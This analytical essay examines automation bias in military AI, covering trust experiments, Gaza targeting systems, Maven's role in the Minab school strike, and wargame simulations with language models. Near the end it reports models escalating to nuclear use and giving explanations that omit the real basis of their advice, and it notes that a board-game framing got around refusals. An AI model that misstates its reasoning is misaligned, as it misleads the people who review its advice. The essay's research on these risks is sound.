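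After each of the first four crises, participants found out whether North Korea had attacked, so those with an AI could learn how far to trust it. In one group, the AI gave reasonable assessments every time. In a second, it made one glaring error, a high-risk warning in a low-risk crisis. A third group had no AI. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly reassuring, but the AI put the chance of attack at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

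In the group whose AI had been reliable, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent in the group without AI and 9.1 per cent in the group that had seen the AI fail. People in the first group also raised their own estimates of the danger, although the AI supposedly had no information beyond the 25 indicators they could read themselves.

This is better evidence of over-reliance than the aircraft task, because participants could build trust in a system before it failed. It also fits the earlier finding that consistently accurate automation can make people less watchful. But the sample was small. The percentages match 11 people out of 35, 3 out of 34 and 4 out of 44, so the main difference is about eight people. About two-thirds of the participants said they had no relevant expertise. No group received the same warning from a human analyst, who might have been just as persuasive.

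The 31 per cent figure is not a forecast of what presidents or generals would do. Three people launched even though the data was reassuring and no AI urged them to, which suggests that some participants misread the situation or didn't take it seriously. Real commanders would have far more reason to be careful. But they might have seen a warning system perform well for years instead of in four short exercises, and might be unable to read the thousands of signals behind its assessment.

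### Military personnel and lethal decisions

An Israeli study tested far more military personnel on a task much closer to targeting. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real decision-support system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel (*Black Box Warfare*, 2026). The abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

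In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes a study he and his colleagues ran, in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The study found no sign of automation bias. Shereshevsky complains that lawyers and ethicists have so often repeated the assumption that people rubber-stamp AI advice that it could become conventional wisdom without anyone having tested it. He also cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

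The result counts against a simple version of the critics' view, that officers trust a recommendation *because* a machine made it. It is weaker evidence that officers check recommendations well, since a reviewer can trust a machine less than a colleague and still trust both too much. For example, if participants approved 70 per cent of the strikes recommended by a human analyst and 60 per cent of those recommended by software, they would show algorithm aversion even if half the approved targets were civilians. Participants in a study also know that someone is examining their judgement, and they have no daily quota of targets to get through. The critics' main argument is about what happens when the volume of targets and pressure from superiors make careful review difficult, which is a separate question from whether people like algorithms.

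In an Australian experiment, AI advice made no detectable difference. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 officer cadets 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. The cadets acted as gunners, using a remote weapon to cover colleagues on a reconnaissance mission in an area where civilians also carried arms. In each clip a stranger appeared, sometimes with a rifle or other gun and sometimes with a camera or phone. The cadets could shoot by clicking a mouse, but only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had on-screen labels like those vision software adds to objects, and some of the labels were wrong.

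Neither correct nor incorrect labels measurably changed the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on what they saw, and point out that optimists and pessimists about AI both tend to assume that soldiers will pay attention to it. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The cadets could also check the AI unusually easily by looking at what the stranger was holding, while an officer reviewing a target profile built from phone records has no check that easy.

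The difference may help explain why these experiments disagree. People seem to discount advice they can check at a glance, as in the Australian clips. In the nuclear experiment, checking the AI meant weighing 25 indicators in less than two minutes, and participants had just seen it get four answers right. But no single military experiment has varied both the difficulty of checking and the system's record, so this is a guess from comparing very different studies.

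In *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Paul Lushenko studied more senior officers, but asked about their attitudes instead of observing their decisions. In October 2023, officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges took a conjoint survey, in which they rated several versions of an imaginary new AI technology that the US Army was using in a major war. Nine features varied at random so that Lushenko could estimate how much each one mattered to the officers. They included the technology's purpose, its precision, how much humans controlled it, how many civilians died and who regulated it.

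Lushenko converted the officers' ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust). Average trust rose from 0.59 when the technology had moderate precision to 0.62 with substantial precision and 0.70 with maximum precision. Officers also trusted it more when it gathered intelligence or protected troops than when it carried out strikes. They preferred some human control to full autonomy, and trusted AI more under international regulation.

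These preferences are sensible, and Lushenko argues that they contradict claims that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. But officers who say they distrust imprecise AI may still accept an imprecise recommendation when they are busy or don't know that it is imprecise. The survey told officers how precise the technology was and how many civilians had died before asking for a rating, whereas an officer approving a strike may have only an estimate of the precision and can't yet know the number of deaths. The study is also meant to be about AI in strategic decisions, but the officers rated a technology that operated on the ground, in the air or in space. Their answers may reflect their views of weapons and drones more than their views of software that advises a general on whether to escalate.

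### Remedies for over-reliance

The most striking result comes from showing people a serious failure during training. In the nuclear experiment, one bad warning in four practice crises lowered the launch rate to that of people without AI. This supports planting errors in exercises, as long as operators later learn that the system was wrong. It also suggests that demonstrations in which the system makes no mistakes could do harm.

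People who have seen a system fail may also ignore it when it detects a real attack. The experiment didn't test this, because the final warning was false for everyone who saw it and ignoring it was always right. To use a veto well, commanders have to accept correct recommendations as well as reject wrong ones. A better experiment would include some true warnings that the other data don't clearly support. It would also test participants again months later, since they saw the failure only minutes before the final crisis.

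General education about AI has less certain effects. The West Point results are encouraging, but the study compared two existing groups rather than assigning cadets to AI training at random. The nine-country results suggest that a little education could backfire, because people with a middling AI background were the most ready to change their answers. That survey didn't follow anyone over time, so it can't show that a short course would make a sceptic over-confident. Still, an army that gives officers a two-hour introduction to AI should test whether they follow wrong advice less often afterwards, not just whether they can define machine learning.

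Explanations have mixed results. In the Israeli study, more detailed information closed the gap in trust between human and AI advice and, according to the abstract, encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. This would help if aversion to AI had been causing people to reject good recommendations. But approving more strikes is an improvement only if the additional targets are lawful, and equal trust in human and AI advice doesn't show that they are.

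In a study outside the military, 200 people estimated prices with AI advice. The study found that explanations could help people spot mistakes, but could also make the system look more competent and shift users' sense of responsibility onto it. The net result could be worse decisions. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that similarly found that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

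An explanation may also leave out the real reason for a recommendation. In the second part of the nuclear experiment, the researcher gave the same crises to two older language models, ten times in each condition. After a run of reliable AI assessments, GPT-3.5 chose to launch in nine of its ten attempts at the final crisis, compared with none when there was no AI assessment. In five of those nine cases, its explanation left out the AI warning and instead described the indicators themselves as dangerous. An officer reading that explanation would have thought the model had independently found signs of an attack. Linking a recommendation to the underlying images or intercepts, which a reviewer can check, is therefore safer than relying on the model's explanation.

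The remedy with the clearest logic is to make people reach their own judgement before they see the AI's. The review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the most effective designs made users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. In the aircraft experiments, every participant gave an answer before receiving advice, and the advice then misled relatively few cadets. In the nuclear experiment, participants saw the AI's assessment alongside the indicators, before they had committed to an answer. This difference in order may have contributed to the different results, but neither experiment compared the two orders, so we can't tell from them how much this remedy helps.

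Unlike in the aircraft task, an officer using real targeting software usually looks at a building because the system has already nominated it, which is the sequence that worried Wood. A headquarters could still hide the system's confidence score and reasons until a reviewer had examined the raw imagery and recorded an opinion. It could also mix in sites that the system had not nominated, so that reviewers couldn't treat appearing on the list as evidence. Both measures take time. If reviewers get only 20 seconds per target, the opinion they record first will probably be a guess.

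## What Gaza, Ukraine and Iran show about human review of targets

Researchers running an experiment know which advice was wrong and can time every answer, but in war mostly only the armed forces have such figures. They have published very little about how long reviewers spend on each target or how often they reject one. Accounts of Gaza, Ukraine and Iran therefore rely heavily on anonymous officers and officials, company claims and government statements.

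### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's military used at least two systems to find targets in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to strike, while Lavender rates people by how likely they are to be fighters. In a statement that November, the military said the goal is a complete match between Gospel's recommendation and an analyst's own identification. A match would be reassuring if the analyst worked independently, but an analyst who deferred to the software would also match it.

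Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that during the May 2021 fighting AI had produced 100 new targets a day, whereas the military used to find about 50 a year in Gaza. Forces attacked about half of the new ones. His figures don't show how many of the rest had been rejected by analysts and how many were still waiting.

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war spoke to him anonymously. They said Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how closely the person resembled known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected fighters.

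By their account, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 per cent were right. About two weeks into the war, commanders then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer, who described himself as a "stamp of approval", said he spent 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. He said he mainly confirmed that the person was a man, because the armed wings had no women.

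Such a check would catch a woman Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male police officer, a fighter's brother, or a man who had been given a fighter's old phone. The officers said errors of this kind occurred. If the 10 per cent error rate held across the list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not fighters. The true number depends on whom the military counted as a fighter, and one of Abraham's sources said the term was applied loosely in Lavender's training data.

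The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The officers were describing practice, so their testimony can be true even if such a rule exists. But the denial about AI contradicts their testimony, and it is hard to reconcile with a talk an Israeli intelligence officer gave in early 2023. He described using machine learning in the 2021 fighting to find unknown members of a group based on its known members. The talk does not confirm the 20-second checks or the figure of 37,000.

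Abraham's evidence is specific, but it comes from only six people who used the system, and nobody outside the military can tell how many strikes followed a 20-second check. Some reviewers may have checked more carefully, since personnel in the Israeli experiments described earlier were wary of software's advice. However, those participants had no superiors demanding more targets.

### Thresholds and rushed operators

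The officer's account only partly supports the usual interpretation of the 20-second figure, that machines overwhelmed their human reviewers. He reported checking "dozens a day", but even sixty checks of 20 seconds each would take only 20 minutes of a shift. He may have had other work, but he may also have kept the checks short because his superiors had told him that more checking was unnecessary.

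Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin therefore emphasise the confidence levels commanders had accepted rather than operators' haste. Some of the testimony supports them. Abraham's sources said that the number of people Lavender marked changed with the score commanders required. They also said that in the first weeks the military allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a strike on a junior fighter, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. The *New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in a strike.

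Suppose that 100 strikes target supposed junior fighters at home, that 10 of them are aimed at the wrong person, and that the limit is 15 civilian deaths per strike. A perfect reviewer would stop the 10 mistaken strikes, preventing up to 160 civilian deaths (the 10 people wrongly marked and up to 150 others). The remaining 90 strikes could still kill up to 1,350 civilians within the limit. This rough calculation gives maximums, not estimates of what happened, but it suggests that the limit could do more harm than poor review.

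Rushed review is still a problem under this reading, because commanders need reviewers to tell them when a threshold is failing. A sample that was 90 per cent right in October is weak evidence of accuracy in December, when the people still alive have moved house, changed phones or started sharing them. Officers who check only a target's sex would not notice that accuracy had fallen.

### Artillery and drone video in Ukraine

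GIS Arta, a Ukrainian program, takes reports of enemy positions from drones and scouts and assigns each one to suitable guns nearby. Press reports in 2022 said that it had cut the time between spotting a target and firing from about 20 minutes to about one, the most widely quoted speed figure from Ukraine. The figure seems to come from people who built or promoted the program, and no independent measurement appears to be public.

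Even if the figure is right, it covers far more than the time spent deciding. Much of the old 20 minutes went on radio calls, map work and finding a free gun, and software can remove those delays without affecting anyone's judgement. But if an officer used to spend two of the 20 minutes deciding whether to fire, and the whole process now takes one, the officer has lost at least half of that deciding time. GIS Arta mainly matches guns to targets that people have already reported, which needs little of what is now called AI.

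Avengers, a vision program that Ukraine's defence ministry developed, is closer to a targeting adviser. It scans video from drones and fixed cameras and marks military vehicles for the people watching. The ministry has said that Avengers detects about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, or roughly 70 an hour. The figure does not show how many detections were duplicates or mistakes, or how long a person looked at each.

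Targets are also easier to review here than they were with Lavender. A reviewer watching the video can see whether the marked object looks like a tank, much as the Australian cadets could see whether a stranger held a rifle or a camera. A tank in a field near the front is far less likely to be a civilian object than a house in a city. Fast review of vehicles in Ukraine is therefore weak evidence that officers can review profiles of people just as fast.

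American officers at a base in Wiesbaden, Germany, also used Maven to help Ukraine. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that they passed on the locations of Russian forces as "points of interest" and avoided calling them targets. This let both governments say that Ukrainians decided what to hit. It also meant that a Ukrainian officer might approve a strike without ever seeing the intelligence behind the location, and that the Americans who had seen it could say they had not approved the strike.

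Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, said in 2023 that his company's software was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. He was describing his own product and gave no figures on human review. The evidence from Ukraine shows that software sped up strikes, but it doesn't show whether decisions got better or worse.

### Maven in the Iran campaign

American and Israeli forces began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and the Americans hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. That rate does not show how long anyone had to review each target, because staff can prepare targets days or years before a war.

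It is uncertain how long staff had to review each target in the Iran campaign, because neither the number of teams nor their hours are public. An explainer in The New Indian Express reports that talks with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, and that staff then had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. If they worked around the clock for three days, a single team would have had about four minutes per target, while 20 teams splitting the list would have had almost an hour and a half.

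*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation from September that ran in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of how the targeting worked. Maven combined more than 150 kinds of data and was used between the first intelligence inputs and the later stages of review. In earlier wars, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

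Those minutes covered drawing up the list, which people still had to review. Under American doctrine, the later stages have traditionally involved imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders, launch crews and "targeteers", who develop targets and match weapons to them. Bloomberg does not say how long each of them spent.

Bloomberg's main sources are officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation of one strike. More than two dozen other people described procedures or gave background. All of them asked for anonymity, and the officials said they could share only some of what they knew. The officials had access to far more of the targeting process than Abraham's six officers did, but outsiders can't check their account against the investigation's records.

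### How the Minab school became a target

On the morning of 28 February, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school's site had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces.

The error began with American intelligence's years-old classification of the whole site as military. Bloomberg's analysis of commercial satellite images indicates that by 2017 walls and entrances separated the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground, but the military did not update its record of the site.

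At least one American analyst noticed the changes and wrote remarks about them in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database that staff use to build targets. For about seven years, the United States therefore had the information that should have removed the school from any target list, but the people reviewing targets were unlikely to see it.

In late February 2026, the administration wanted an opening attack that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Guard's navy was a high-priority target for US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other potential targets. The site still had its old label as a Guard facility, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

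According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, UN investigators reported that the United States relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This is compatible with an outdated label, since a report about a Guard commander would seem more credible if the building were listed as a Guard facility. But it would mean that someone had a specific and recent reason to strike the site, so correcting the label might not have saved the school.

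The target then went through several human reviews. According to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's findings, confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. Adding reviewers helps much less when they all rely on the same record, just as agreement between several AI systems is weak evidence if they share a false report.

### The check that staff thought Maven was making

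Some Centcom staff expected Maven to warn them if the intelligence on a target was stale or inconsistent, according to the officials in the Los Angeles Times account. Why they believed this is unclear. A person who expects such a warning will take its absence as a sign that the intelligence is current and consistent.

Suppose that 5 per cent of the entries on a target list are out of date, and that officers believe the software flags 80 per cent of such entries and never flags a good one. When no flag appears, they should put the chance that an entry is out of date at

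(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1 per cent

If the software doesn't check for stale entries, the chance that an entry is stale is still 5 per cent. On a list of 1,000 targets, the officers would expect about 10 stale entries when there were really 50, so spending less time on fresh imagery would seem reasonable to them.

This is a kind of automation bias that the aircraft and nuclear experiments did not test. In those experiments, people followed bad advice from a machine. Here, staff seem to have relied on a function that the software did not have, or at least did not perform reliably. A training course could correct that belief simply by listing what the software does not check, which supports the view that training is the answer.

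Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data that goes into Maven. They also said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contracts describe them.

### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

A separate team might have questioned the target. After an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up units to map where civilians live and work, assess who is likely to be present, and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Target reviews by these units were not required, but officials told Bloomberg that they had become routine.

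Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these units. People with direct knowledge said he cut staff across several teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the staffing cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations.

Even if planners had included the remaining person, the list would have been far too long for one person to review. Someone working three 12-hour days would have had about two minutes for each of 1,000 targets. A team of ten would have had more than 20 minutes per target, probably long enough to look at a recent satellite image and notice a school playground.

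It is still unknown whether the team would have caught the error, and the officials did not claim that it would have. The team might have started from the same database. But its job was to look for civilians rather than confirm a military target, so it had more reason than the other reviewers to look at what was on the ground. That would have given it some of the independence that helped Petrov and the captain of the *Sides*.

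### Investigations and death tolls

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, reported in September 2026 that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and that the damage did not come from a stray missile or an attack on the neighbouring base, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

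The mission also reported that the missiles struck the school twice, a short time apart, and that the second explosion hit the upper floor, where children had moved after the first. This detail comes from YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), an article by a campaigning outlet. The article adds that the investigators interviewed 73 people for the report and used satellite images, video and analysis of the munitions. The interviews also had to cover Iran's crackdown on protesters, a large part of the report.

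Such evidence can establish what hit the building but is less able to show what American officers knew, and the UN and Bloomberg accounts partly conflict on that point. The UN mission concluded that the United States acted recklessly, "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Officials cited by Bloomberg describe reviewers who were confident the target was military. Individual reviewers could have been sincerely wrong while the organisation was reckless, because its leaders knew they were hurrying through a long list of targets with almost no civilian-harm staff. The mission's finding fits those leaders better than it fits an imagery specialist who trusted the file.

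"Reasonable grounds to believe" is also a lower standard than the proof a criminal court needs to convict, and the report is not legally binding. The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council as unserious, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

Estimates of the number of dead differ:

| Source | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian judiciary's news agency, 3 March | about 150, adding up its categories | "at least 110", but its figures for boys and girls add up to 120 |
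| Iranian authorities' overall toll | 168 | most of the dead, according to state media |
| UN mission | more than 150 | about 120 |
| Bloomberg | more than 150 | at least 123 |

The Iranian figures come from Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) and Gulf News, and the UN's come from Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The first breakdown counted 66 boys, 54 girls, 26 teachers and four parents. Amnesty also notes that the authorities published pictures of 119 dead children on 7 March. An Iranian-American journalist quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* objected that nobody outside the regime had confirmed the toll. The later totals may also depend partly on Iranian sources, since Reuters attributed the UN mission's figures to Iranian officials.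 No published estimate puts the death toll at only a few people.

The Pentagon has also investigated, and in March Hegseth announced that a general from outside Centcom would lead a command investigation. By then, a preliminary inquiry had pointed to outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information that Centcom staff used to set the coordinates, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026). Later reports agree that the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, although ARY wrote that the Pentagon had.

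As of mid-October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its findings, though officials told Bloomberg that the report had been almost complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers had told some Pentagon staff they meant to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. Until the report appears, the account of Maven's role depends largely on anonymous officials, who may have their own reasons to blame software, staffing cuts or political leaders.

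### Whether people or software were to blame

Palantir denies that Maven failed. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in the system or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. The New Indian Express similarly stresses that no published reporting shows an AI deciding by itself to attack a school.

There is a good case that humans, not AI, were to blame. People labelled the site, failed to correct the label, kept the analyst's note in a separate system, cut the civilian-harm staff, and chose the date and size of the attack. The same sort of error has happened without AI. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because officers had misidentified the building and the databases they checked did not show the embassy's location. An intelligence officer had doubts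 about the target beforehand, but his warnings did not stop the strike.

The comparison shows that a bad database and a doubter whose concerns aren't properly heard are enough to cause such a disaster. But Maven may still have made a difference at Minab. Its speed helped make it possible to prepare so many targets for the first day, and staff who expected it to catch stale data may have checked less carefully themselves. The Pentagon's investigators reportedly count over-reliance on AI among the causes.

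Nobody can yet say how large that contribution was. Without Maven, Centcom might have prepared fewer targets, and the school might not have been among them. But the Guard's navy was a priority, so planners working by hand from the same database might well have chosen the same building. To settle this, the Pentagon would have to release records showing how Maven ranked the site, what reviewers saw on their screens and whether anyone opened a recent image.

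According to a person familiar with the work, Palantir has since built a function into Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags problems that human reviewers may have missed, and it has already caught some anomalies. If so, software could have helped prevent the error, and other targets had faulty files too. The function also gives staff a better reason to relax when no warning appears. How much they should relax depends on the share of stale entries it misses, which Palantir has not published.

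### The four tests at Minab

Of the four tests set out earlier, the commanders' authority at Minab most clearly failed the one on information. On the published account, the commanders knew what the system recommended but not that its basis was years out of date. The missing information was visible in commercial satellite images, and an analyst had written it down. This differs from the problem of unreadable AI reasoning that Hill and Blair worry about, because nobody needed to understand how Maven ranked targets to see that the building was a school.

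The role of time pressure is harder to judge. Officials say that the order for an overwhelming attack left less time for the work, and a hurried reviewer is less likely to ask for new images. But the military also had about seven years after the analyst's note to correct the record, the school was a fixed site, and the United States chose when the war would start. Superiors therefore created the shortage of time, in the sense that Amoroso and colleagues use, and commanders could have eased it by striking unverified fixed sites later or not at all. Doing so would have sacrificed some surprise, which may have mattered for missile launchers but probably mattered little for this building.

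The available accounts contain little information about the power to refuse. Nothing public suggests that an officer doubted the Minab target and was overruled, or that anyone was afraid to object. Reviewers who believed the site was military had no reason to refuse, so their formal right to refuse made no difference. The analyst from 2019 and the civilian-harm team were the most likely to have had a reason, but neither took part in the decision. A more serious question is whether a commander could have told the White House that 1,000 targets were too many to check, and no official has answered it in public.

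Many people and organisations share responsibility for the strike. The Defense Intelligence Agency reportedly supplied the old data, Centcom's staff used it, its commanders approved the target, Hegseth cut the team that might have checked the target again, and the administration demanded speed. Palantir points to the government as the owner of the data. Donald Trump initially suggested that Iran was to blame, then said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

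Admiral Cooper said in March that humans would always make the final decisions, and the commander who approved the target is formally responsible. But it would be unfair to hold that commander alone responsible if the file was wrong, the warning was in another system and the team that looks for civilians had no part in the process. Assigning blame fairly requires identifying the people who knew these safeguards were missing and had the power to restore them, some of whom outrank anyone who reviewed the target.

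## Whether AI advice makes escalation more or less likely

Investigators can reconstruct much of what went wrong at Minab from satellite images, databases and officials' accounts. No comparable evidence exists for AI advice to a leader in a nuclear crisis, so researchers simulate such crises, usually with language models playing the leaders. The best-known simulation came from King's College London in February 2026. Singer writes that its models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", and he accepts as accurate a newspaper headline saying AI models are more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. But the study had no human players to compare the models with, and the 95 per cent is a share of games, not of decisions.

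### The King's College London simulation

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* describes a simulation in which three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

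Each turn, a model assesses the situation and its opponent, predicts the opponent's next move, and then chooses a public signal of its intentions and an action, which need not match the signal. Both sides act at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that range from complete surrender through sanctions, conventional war and nuclear threats to an all-out attack on the enemy's capital and population. Payne scores these actions from −95 to 1,000 but shows the models only verbal descriptions.

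The side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two scores, and a side that gets far enough ahead wins outright. Threats to destroy cities gain little territory unless one side has already used a nuclear weapon. Nuclear moves carry a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that pushes the action one to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident knows it was accidental. Both sides lose forces as the fighting intensifies, but the scoring does not count civilian deaths.

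These rules rewarded escalation. A model that held back while its rival attacked automatically lost territory, and using one small nuclear weapon made later threats more valuable. The models had access to the changes in territory after each turn, but not to the scores.

### What the 95 per cent counts

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side made a move that Payne scores at 450 or higher, where 450 is a tactical nuclear strike on a military target in the disputed area. This count does not show that both sides used nuclear weapons or that any city was destroyed. Scores above 450 also include two kinds of threat against cities, so slightly fewer games may have included an actual nuclear explosion. The exception was apparently the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, which lasted 40 turns without either side going beyond hints about nuclear weapons. Payne also gives a figure of 95 per cent,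 easily confused with the first, for games in which both sides at least made such hints.

Most individual moves were not nuclear strikes. Payne counts 28 moves at 450 or above, excluding those made in a game's last turn. Even if both sides had made such a move in the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of roughly 650 moves, or about one in nine.

The models differed in how far they went. The table converts Payne's percentages into games, out of 14 for each model.

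| Model | Reached the level of a tactical strike | Reached the level of a threat against cities | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Gemini deliberately chose an all-out attack. GPT-5.2 never did, but it twice chose a very high level of escalation that an accident then raised to an all-out attack. In one of these cases, it had described its planned strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". Claude repeatedly threatened cities but went no further.

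Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, if only symbolically, and no model ever chose one. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may be the cause, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The set-up offers a simpler explanation, since conceding would have meant losing territory, and several briefings included warnings that backing down would invite defections by allies or challenges around the world.

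The opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear move of any kind, including signalling. If real leaders reacted the same way, an AI that recommended a nuclear threat to make an enemy back down would usually be giving bad advice.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without one, its highest move typically scored 175, the score for deploying tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, its highest move typically scored 900, and it won six of eight. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the rest of the scenario, because in some deadline games the models were also told that their country faced annihilation. But one deadline game concerned mining rights, and there too GPT-5.2 used a nuclear weapon on the last turn because it was behind. A model that seemed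 restrained in a slow exercise might therefore advise very differently when a missile warning gives a president ten minutes to decide.

### Earlier simulations and human experts

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put eight copies of the same language model in charge of eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated in some way, often suddenly, and most did so even when the simulation began without a conflict. The countries tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. Because all the countries in each simulation ran on the same model, the results don't show how a model would treat a rival less prone to escalation.

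To test whether people would have done better, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models in the same wargame. In the game, Chinese militia vessels confront an American carrier group near Taiwan. Each team advises the president on how to respond and how far to use a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfires and kills Chinese militia members, and the team must plan its next response. Each model simulated a team of six, including its discussion.

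Over the two rounds the teams could choose from 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched the experts on 10, and the newer GPT-4o matched them on only 9. The results are more mixed than Payne's summary, which says the study found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts. In the first round all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets.

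A clearer difference appeared in the second round, after de-escalation in the first. Expert teams then turned aggressive 65 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4, 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. The margins of error are wide because there were only 48 expert teams, and even the largest gap falls only just outside them.

The models also reacted to instructions in ways that would worry a commander. Lamparth and colleagues ran the game with and without the president's three priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. Adding the priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels. Longer simulated discussions made all three models more aggressive, even though the imaginary advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony".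 Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the team did. A staff using such a model to play a cautious rival and then a reckless one might get much the same moves from both.

### Simulated leaders and real advisers

Nothing was at stake in any of these simulations, though that matters less for models than for people. A human player may behave more carefully in a real war, but a model is in no danger in either case, and its only information about the stakes comes from people. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences, and the models still escalated.

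However, the way people describe a decision to a model can greatly affect its response. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. The researchers therefore presented the same decision as a move in a board game, and all nine of their models then took part. A model may thus choose nuclear strikes in a simulation even though it would refuse to discuss them if asked directly. The refusals are only partly reassuring, because an armed force is unlikely to buy an adviser that won't discuss nuclear weapons and would probably ask for a version that will.

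Long games also make it hard to tell which part of the prompt had an effect. *The Prompt War* (2025) argues that games between AIs over many turns produce escalation patterns too complex to reveal simple causes. It instead gives a model one short description of a possible military intervention, changes a few details such as the number of civilian casualties, and repeats each version 100 times. This method isolates causes better, but it leaves out the opponent's reaction, which is what makes a crisis dangerous.

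The most important limitation is that the models played leaders, not advisers. Payne told them to act as "President Alpha", who worries about looking weak, or "Premier Beta", who has staked his reputation on defying the other side. An adviser has no position of power to defend and would usually answer a narrower question. Rivera and colleagues think that AI advising humans is more likely and safer than AI acting alone, although they share the worry that human approval could become a formality.

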